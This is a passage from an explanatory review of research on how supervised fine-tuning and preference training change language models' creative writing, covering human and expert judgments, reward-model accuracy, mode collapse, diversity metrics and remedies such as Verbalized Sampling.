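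For the human test, three professional annotators compared stories from the trained model with stories from the original Qwen3-4B. Each judged 500 pairs, with the models' names hidden and the order random, and answered seven questions about each pair.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---:|
| Better story overall | 70.5% |
| More creative | 66.5% |
| Better character and world development | 66.3% |
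| More interesting and original | 66.1% |
| Better plot | 66.1% |
| Follows the prompt better | 65.0% |
| More coherent | 61.5% |

The trained model's overall lead is convincing. All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.55. Even if the three verdicts on each pair count as one observation, the margin of error around 70.5% is about 4 points. The annotators showed no sign of favoring the trained model more when its stories were longer.

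It is harder to say whether the stories became more original. The six specific rates are all within 5 points of one another. The model may have improved at everything, or the annotators may have decided which story they liked and then favored it on most questions. Asking whether a story is "interesting and original" also combines two qualities, and a story can easily have one without the other.

One of the paper's sample pairs shows how a story can improve without becoming much more original. The prompt asks for a story about a first date on which a former hacker notices that his companion's phone has a weak lock. The original model's story repeats a passage about banned playing cards almost word for word, and the trained model's story doesn't make this mistake. But both have the same moral, that the real vulnerability is in people rather than the phone. A reader would have good reason to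 prefer the trained model's story even without finding its idea fresher.

This experiment also can't settle whether RLHF beats SFT, because the comparison model, Qwen3-4B, was already a finished, instruction-tuned chat model rather than an SFT-only counterpart. The result does show that more reinforcement learning, guided by a model's own judgments, can improve such a model's fiction. The improvement seems to have required a substantial change in the model. When Motwani and colleagues added a KL penalty, which holds a model close to its starting point, the trained model's win rate with an AI judge fell from 73.9% to 50.5%.

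### Expert judges and ordinary readers

Experts and ordinary readers can judge the same writing very differently. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers compete with language models at imitating 50 celebrated authors. Nearly all the writers had a Master of Fine Arts degree in writing or were studying for one. Writers and models received the same instructions: 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of what to write. Each excerpt was 200 to 450 words.

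GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first wrote from these instructions alone. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. For each pair of human and AI excerpts, three of the 28 writers and five lay readers chose the better one by majority vote, without knowing that AI was involved. No writer judged their own work. The judges also chose, separately, which excerpt was closer to the author's style.

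| Judges and question | AI preferred, instructions only | AI preferred, after fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts, writing quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay readers, writing quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers, closeness to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The abstract's claim that lay readers "consistently preferred AI writing" overstates the first result. With 150 pairs, the interval around 56% runs from about 48% to 64%, and the paper describes the lay readers as having no clear preference at that stage. They also agreed very little with one another, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.07 and 0.22, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts on writing quality. The experts' higher agreement fits earlier work by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, which Fein and colleagues cite as evidence that expert writers largely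 agree when they rank poems and prose.

The judges' reasons help explain the gap. Lay readers mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations and paid more attention to the narrator's voice, specific images and what a scene revealed about a character. But in an interview after the test, one expert admitted to looking mainly for readability and perhaps passing over more unusual writing.

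The choice of judges could therefore determine whether RLHF or SFT comes out ahead. Ordinary readers might reward a smooth, clear style that experts find bland or overwritten. They are probably the right judges for a company that writes birthday messages for the public, but a claim that a model writes like a professional author needs judges who know how professional authors write.

#### Supervised training changed the experts' minds

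The fine-tuning that raised the experts' preference for AI writing by 45 percentage points was entirely supervised. The researchers split each author's books into passages, had GPT-4o summarize each passage, and trained the model to write the original passage from its summary.

Part of that rise could have other causes. The first comparison used three models and 50 authors, while the second used only GPT-4o and 30 authors. The experts' 62% is based on only 90 pairs, so its confidence interval is about 52% to 72%. But differences in models and authors seem unlikely to explain most of a rise this large. As in the Islamic ethics experiment described earlier, excellent examples appear to have made a big difference.

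This doesn't show that SFT is better than RLHF for creative writing. GPT-4o had already been through preference training before the extra SFT, and the study didn't include a version without preference training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning may have removed clichés, awkward phrasing and ornamental language that experts recognized as signs of AI. If so, SFT on literature corrected weaknesses in a finished chat model, but those weaknesses could have come from any stage of its earlier training.

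The task also tested value much more than novelty, because writers and models had to imitate an author and cover events from an existing passage. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reasonably point out that choosing words, rhythm and point of view still takes originality. But the judges weren't asked about originality, and a convincing imitation of Marilynne Robinson doesn't show that a model could develop a voice of its own.

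### Can reward models recognize better writing?

RLHF can improve stories only if its reward model scores better stories higher than worse ones. Ying and colleagues tested whether reward models can do this, using WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts in 51 categories, from poetry and science fiction to product manuals. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and had annotators score the rest from 0 to 3. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

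On average, four standard reward models chose the better text only 52.7% of the time, and fourteen AI judges did so 53.9% of the time. But Ying and colleagues report that reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, a general test that emphasizes safety, facts and following instructions. They conclude that current RLHF methods mainly teach models to detect objective errors rather than to recognize creativity, style or emotional power.

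That conclusion goes somewhat too far. One of the standard models, RM-Mistral-7B, chose correctly in 62.6% of the English pairs, which is clearly better than chance. Another was built for mathematics, so its failure with poetry is not surprising. The paper also lists almost identical English results in each genre for two different models, which looks like a copying error and makes the average less reliable.

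Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better. The three that Ying and colleagues tested averaged about 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. The paper's headline figure for this kind of model, 81.8%, is the English score of the best one. The pairs also weren't closely matched for length, although the paper says they were. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so the models may have made some of their correct choices by favoring longer texts.

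Reward models can learn more about fiction from training data about fiction. Fein and colleagues built LitBench from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. They formed pairs in which one story had clearly more votes despite being posted later, so extra time on the site couldn't explain its lead. The more popular story was longer in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

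Reward models trained on these pairs predicted the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the AI judges tested. Forum votes measure popularity rather than creativity, though they may partly reflect originality. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, while many of the losing ones felt dry.

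The difference between 52.7% and 78% accuracy matters a lot in training. By the formula given earlier for choosing between two answers, when a reward model is right 52.7% of the time, the story it picks beats a third one only 50.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a model that is right 78% of the time. The weaker model's scores would provide almost no information about which story was better, so reinforcement learning would instead push the writing toward whatever else raised the score.

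The 78% was for stories written by people, but the reward model did less well with AI stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked crowdworkers to compare the reward model's highest-scoring story with its lowest-scoring one. The crowdworkers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%, a small gap for stories at opposite ends of a ranking of 64. Some of their disagreement with the reward model may come from differences among readers, since Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay judges often disagreed with one another.

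## Variety across many answers to the same prompt

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows three responses from a chat model to the same prompt, which asked for a short story starting with "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man named Liam is left behind.

As with the earlier example of the lighthouse keeper, a comparison of single answers can't detect the repetition, however many raters or prompts it uses. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to the other model's answer. The win rate on prompt $x$ is

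$$W(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, w(y)$$

Each answer adds its own term to the sum, regardless of how much it resembles the others. If the Elara story wins 70% of the time, a model that always writes it has the same win rate as a model that writes a hundred unrelated stories that each win 70% of the time. A model can therefore maximize $W$ by writing the most popular story every time.

When a model's answers concentrate on a few typical ones, researchers call it *mode collapse*. Testing for it requires several answers from each model to the same prompt and a measure of how much they differ.

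### How to measure variety

The oldest measures count shared words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each of a model's answers with its other answers and averages the results, so a high score means little variety. Such measures can miss a plot repeated in different words. The openings "The old keeper lit the lamp" and "The old keeper lit the fire" share four of their five word pairs, but "An elderly man switched on his lighthouse" shares none with either, although it describes much the same scene.

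Distance in meaning is meant to catch that. It uses the same cosine similarity as the RLSR reward described earlier, but compares a model's answers with one another instead of with an example. If $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents answer $i$, the score for $K$ answers is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A score of 0 means that all the answers have the same representation. The score's accuracy depends on the model that produces the representations, which may treat two stories about lighthouses as similar even if one is a comedy and the other a murder mystery.

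The effective number of distinct answers is easier to interpret. If a model's stories fall into separate plots with shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$, it is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Four equally common plots give an effective number of 4. If one plot appears in 70% of the stories and three others appear in 10% each, the effective number is about 1.9, because the three rare plots add little. The sum in the denominator is also the chance that two people who send the same prompt get the same plot, so an effective number of 2 means this happens half the time.

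Stories aren't already sorted by plot, so some researchers use the Vendi score, which estimates an effective number from the similarities between answers. The score is 1 when all the answers are identical and $K$ when they are all completely dissimilar. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of shares is, instead of the sum of squares. For the uneven plots above, the entropy formula gives 2.6 rather than 1.9, so figures from the two formulas aren't comparable.

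People also seem able to judge variety fairly consistently, at least when they are told what to compare. Zhang and colleagues had annotators rate pairs of texts from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", with a definition of similarity for each task, such as plot for stories. Agreement between annotators was 0.87 for stories and 0.86 for jokes, but only 0.54 for poems.

### Two early results that seem to conflict

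For its 2023 *Llama 2* report, Meta drew 25 answers to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts at a range of temperatures, and used Self-BLEU to measure how similar the answers were. On factual prompts, the RLHF models gave nearly the same answer even at high temperatures. On creative prompts, they kept more of their variety, and a higher temperature still produced more varied answers. Meta concluded that RLHF had taught the model to adapt to the type of prompt.

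Most users would want this behavior, since France has one capital and a poem can be written in many ways. But 10 creative prompts is a very small sample, and Self-BLEU can miss ideas repeated in different words.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with SFT and then PPO, using the Reddit posts and human comparisons from the 2020 summarization study. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on whether sentences from different summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference.

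RLHF also reduced variety across summaries of different posts, but only slightly. Comparing these summaries helps detect a style that a model uses whatever the subject.

The two results are compatible, because a summary is closer to a factual answer than to a poem. A short Reddit post has a limited number of good summaries, and a model that has learned which facts matter should include them every time. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences when they applied the same measures to the AlpacaFarm models' answers to general instructions. They suspect that the measures work poorly on long texts, and RLHF's longer answers further complicate the comparison. Their paper is good evidence that RLHF makes summaries less varied, but much weaker evidence about its effect on stories.

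But Kirk and colleagues also found that the RLHF models did better than the SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt, according to a GPT-4 judge. The RLHF and SFT summarizers got worse by similar amounts when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles. On instructions with several steps that built on one another, the RLHF model lost much less of its performance than the SFT model did.

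In their experiments, a stronger KL penalty reduced variety further and also lowered performance. Under the exact solution given earlier, a strong enough penalty would restore some variety, so real training can end up far from that solution.

### The model that hadn't had RLHF

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse partly rests on a mistake about one model. In 2022, the widely read post *Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (the Davinci002 of the AlpacaFarm study) put a large share of its probability on 97 when asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The post linked this to RLHF, but OpenAI later revealed that it had fine-tuned the model on highly rated answers, without reinforcement learning.

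In 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF training. Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the concentration on 97 disappeared in the newer model. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have the most spread-out probabilities.

The recheck corrected the record about 97, but it doesn't rule out that RLHF reduces variety. Conjecture tried only a few prompts, and added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report had since shown that RLHF concentrated a model's probabilities on some tasks. A commenter objected that a model can have many likely next words at every step and still end every story with a wedding party. The commenter had also found that text-davinci-003 stuck to one kind of poem far more than its predecessor did.

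Random choices are a convenient test of variety because the right distribution is known in advance, but recent models still fail it. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 chose Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when every option should have been equally likely.

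Raising the temperature may not help. The same paper found cases where the favorite option's raw score was more than 14 points above its rivals'. With a gap of 14, the favorite is about 1.2 million times as likely as a rival at $T=1$, and still about 1,100 times as likely at $T=2$. These results concern instruction-tuned models in general, so they don't show whether SFT or preference tuning reduced the variety.

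### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Researchers need checkpoints from each training stage to find out which one is responsible. Karouzos and colleagues used checkpoints from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about values. Besides the Think and Instruct models described earlier, they tested RL-Zero models, which were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO.

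These are the average changes in distance in meaning, as a share of the base model's:

| Olmo 3 models | SFT | DPO | Final reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Both ordinary routes lost about two thirds of the base model's variety, with the largest loss during SFT. DPO had little effect on the Think model's variety, apparently because SFT had left little to remove. The Instruct model had more variety left after SFT, and DPO removed about 37% of it, equal to 23% of the base model's variety.

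Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. The Think model imitated about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, and further SFT on examples from a wider range of sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. This explanation fits the SFT objective, since a model learns fewer ways to answer by imitating two similar models than by imitating a broader set of examples. However, the two training routes differ in more than the number of sources, so the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

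Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose two ways SFT reduces the variety of a model's answers. It can neglect rare patterns in the examples, and it can make the model forget some of what it learned from its original training text. For instance, if 5% of the example poems don't rhyme, the tuned model may rhyme every time, even though the base model could write free verse.

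#### Better stories, fewer kinds

For stories, Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts. They used the Vendi score to measure the effective number of distinct stories in each set of 16, and GPT-4.1 mini to compare each tuned model's stories with the base model's.

| Stage | Effective number, Think | Effective number, Instruct | Win rate against base, Think | Win rate against base, Instruct |
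|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 6.9 | 6.9 | – | – |
| After SFT | 2.9 | 3.2 | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| After DPO | 2.6 | 2.8 | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| After final reinforcement learning | 2.6 | 2.6 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The final models' stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Comparing single answers would have shown the improvement but not the loss of variety.

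This doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the opponent is a base model that the SFT models already beat 93–97% of the time. SFT also accounts for 86% of the total fall in the effective number for Instruct and 93% for Think. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the Instruct model's rise from 93.1% to 96.9% implies that DPO would beat SFT about 70% of the time, but that estimate is unreliable when both models win nearly every comparison. In addition, Olmo 3's preference pairs didn't come from people.

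Some of the base model's variety was probably worthless, since a story that turns into an unrelated web page is very different from the other answers to the same prompt. The RL-Zero models kept essentially all of the base model's variety in stories, but they won only about half of their comparisons with it. Their training didn't reward good fiction, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can improve stories while keeping them varied.

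The final Think model's stories were more similar in meaning than the base model's, but more varied in wording. Distance in meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final model, while a score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This is a good reason to distrust Llama 2's result on creative prompts, which relied on word overlap.

Writing out reasoning before the answer didn't cause the narrowing. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from doing this, variety barely changed in most tasks, though stories became slightly more varied.

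Preference tuning seems to matter more for poems. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from the Tülu 3 70B models, again by distance in meaning, and found 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT caused about 70% of the total loss, but DPO then removed nearly half of the variety that remained. Someone comparing an RLHF model with the SFT model it was trained from would see only this second loss.

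### Why preference training might favor the familiar

Zhang and colleagues argue that raters themselves are part of the cause. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters prefer typical text even when it is no better, a reward model will learn the same preference. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

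where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real merit and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term, which doesn't affect the result.) The starting model's probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stands for how typical the answer is. Putting this reward into the exact solution for RLHF gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{(\alpha/\beta) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

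The bias raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1, so among equally good answers, the common ones become more common and the rare ones rarer.

Suppose a starting model chooses among three equally good plots with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha = \beta$, so the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The least common plot now appears in about one story in ten instead of one in five, and the effective number of plots falls from 2.6 to 2.0, although no plot was better than another.

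Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, an older Nvidia dataset. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

This supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from log-probabilities per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, putting their estimate of 0.57 directly into the formula would give a power of 6.7. If the estimate applies to the average over 200 tokens, the power is only about 1.03. The exact figure also depends on the scale of the rewards, so the published $\alpha$ is not a reliable basis for predicting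 how much variety a model will lose.

Even when two answers are equally correct, the more probable one may be clearer or better organized, and then raters are right to prefer it. HelpSteer's general requests also provide little evidence about what readers want from fiction.

Typicality bias can't fully explain the loss of variety. Most of the loss in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 came during SFT, before any preference training, and ordinary RLHF can narrow a model without this bias, as in the earlier example of the hundred stories. But the theory does explain why the plots that remain would be familiar rather than random.

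Raising the temperature is an imperfect remedy for the typicality effect, which raises probabilities to a power, as lowering the temperature does. Sampling whole answers with their probabilities raised to the power $1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$ would remove the effect, but it would also weaken the model's preference for answers that really are better. Ordinary temperature settings act on one token at a time, so they can add odd words long before they add new plots.

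### The case that RLHF gives more usable variety

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety should count only among answers that are good enough, because a user who asks for story ideas has no use for incoherent ones. They found that preference-tuned models produced more variety by this standard than SFT models from the same families.

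Their clearest test used computer programs, where both quality and sameness have exact definitions. For each of 108 open-ended tasks, a model wrote 32 programs. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and always returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every input. The basic measure is

$$\text{effective variety} = \frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of programs written}}$$

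Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning led to more duplicates among valid programs, but it produced so many more valid programs that the user still had a wider choice. In a hypothetical example, an SFT model might write 32 programs, of which 12 are valid and 10 of those are different. A preference-tuned model might also write 32, of which 28 are valid and 16 of those are different. The share of valid programs that are different falls from 83% to 57%, but effective variety, the share of all programs that are both valid and different, rises from 31% to 50%.

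This is a strong reply for tasks where the SFT model often fails. Karouzos and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of Olmo 3's lost variety came from less variety among correct answers, and the rest came from making fewer mistakes. On IFEval, though, 83% of the loss remained among answers that met the constraints.

The evidence for stories is less convincing. Shypula and colleagues used 100 prompts from WritingPrompts and had GPT-4.1 mini score each story's quality and each pair's similarity, both from 0 to 1. The score for a pair was

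$$d = V_1 V_2 (1 - S)$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two quality scores and $S$ is the similarity. Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models on this measure, but their stories were more alike when the judge ignored quality.

Multiplying the scores can hide that loss. Two excellent stories with $V = 0.9$ and $S = 0.7$ score 0.24, while two decent, very different stories with $V = 0.5$ and $S = 0.2$ score 0.20. The first pair scores higher because its stories are better, even though a reader might feel that she had read the same story twice. Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates when they checked valid programs, but they didn't repeat that check for stories.

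Human readers could settle this more directly. An experimenter could draw 10 stories per prompt from an RLHF model and 10 from the SFT model it was trained from, then ask one group of readers which stories are worth keeping and another group to sort the kept stories by idea. If the RLHF model has 9 good stories covering 3 ideas and the SFT model has 5 good stories covering 5, a user who wants one story should choose the RLHF model, and a user looking for ideas should choose the SFT model. The experimenter should repeat the test at several temperatures, since the SFT model may write more good stories at a lower temperature.

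### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. In Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for, say, five stories and the probability of each. They argue that the most typical answer to "tell me a joke" is one typical joke, whereas a typical answer to a request for a range of jokes has to contain different ones. For the "Without a goodbye" prompt, the method produced stories about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

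People rated the variety of pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Several answers in a list | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list produced almost all of the gain for jokes but made no real difference for stories, where asking for probabilities helped. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later reported that Verbalized Sampling, which asks for probabilities, did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of the answers within 50 tries when the user's prompt asked for a plain list and 84% when it also asked for probabilities. These questions are very different from stories, so asking for probabilities may still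 help with fiction.

Asking for several answers can reduce their quality. An AI judge rated answers somewhat lower when they came from list prompts or basic Verbalized Sampling, though the decline was smaller in larger models. Versions of Verbalized Sampling that added reasoning or several turns avoided the decline and improved quality in the larger models.

Verbalized Sampling shows that post-training hasn't erased all the variety. With this method, the Tülu 3 model's poems scored about 30% for variety after every training stage, including DPO, which cut the score for ordinary requests to 10.8%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was removing the model's written reasoning. Asking for a range of answers seems to work considerably better.

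Developers can also change preference training. In Creative Preference Optimization, Ismayilzada and colleagues modified DPO so that it can give more weight to a preferred answer that differs from other preferred answers to the same prompt. They drew 16 answers per prompt from each model, and automatic measures showed more variety than with SFT or ordinary DPO. But they varied the temperature and other decoding settings between answers, so the result doesn't show how varied the answers would be at fixed settings. The weighting also favors unusual examples in the training data and doesn't directly penalize a model for repeating itself. Other researchers have instead built the preference pairs themselves to favor diverse answers.

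Much of the loss of variety comes from SFT, so it makes sense to intervene there as well. Klypa and Cherednichenko changed the SFT loss function so that tokens the model gives a low probability generally count for more, which helps it learn rare patterns. The new loss function also discourages overconfident predictions, to limit forgetting. They report more varied answers of similar quality across several models. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking SFT examples from more sources, which is sensible, though they didn't test it on its own.

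None of this has solved the problem. *PRISM* (October 2026), a paper on a new sampling method and unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name, reported that post-trained models still showed mode collapse and that existing remedies rarely let users get more variety on demand.
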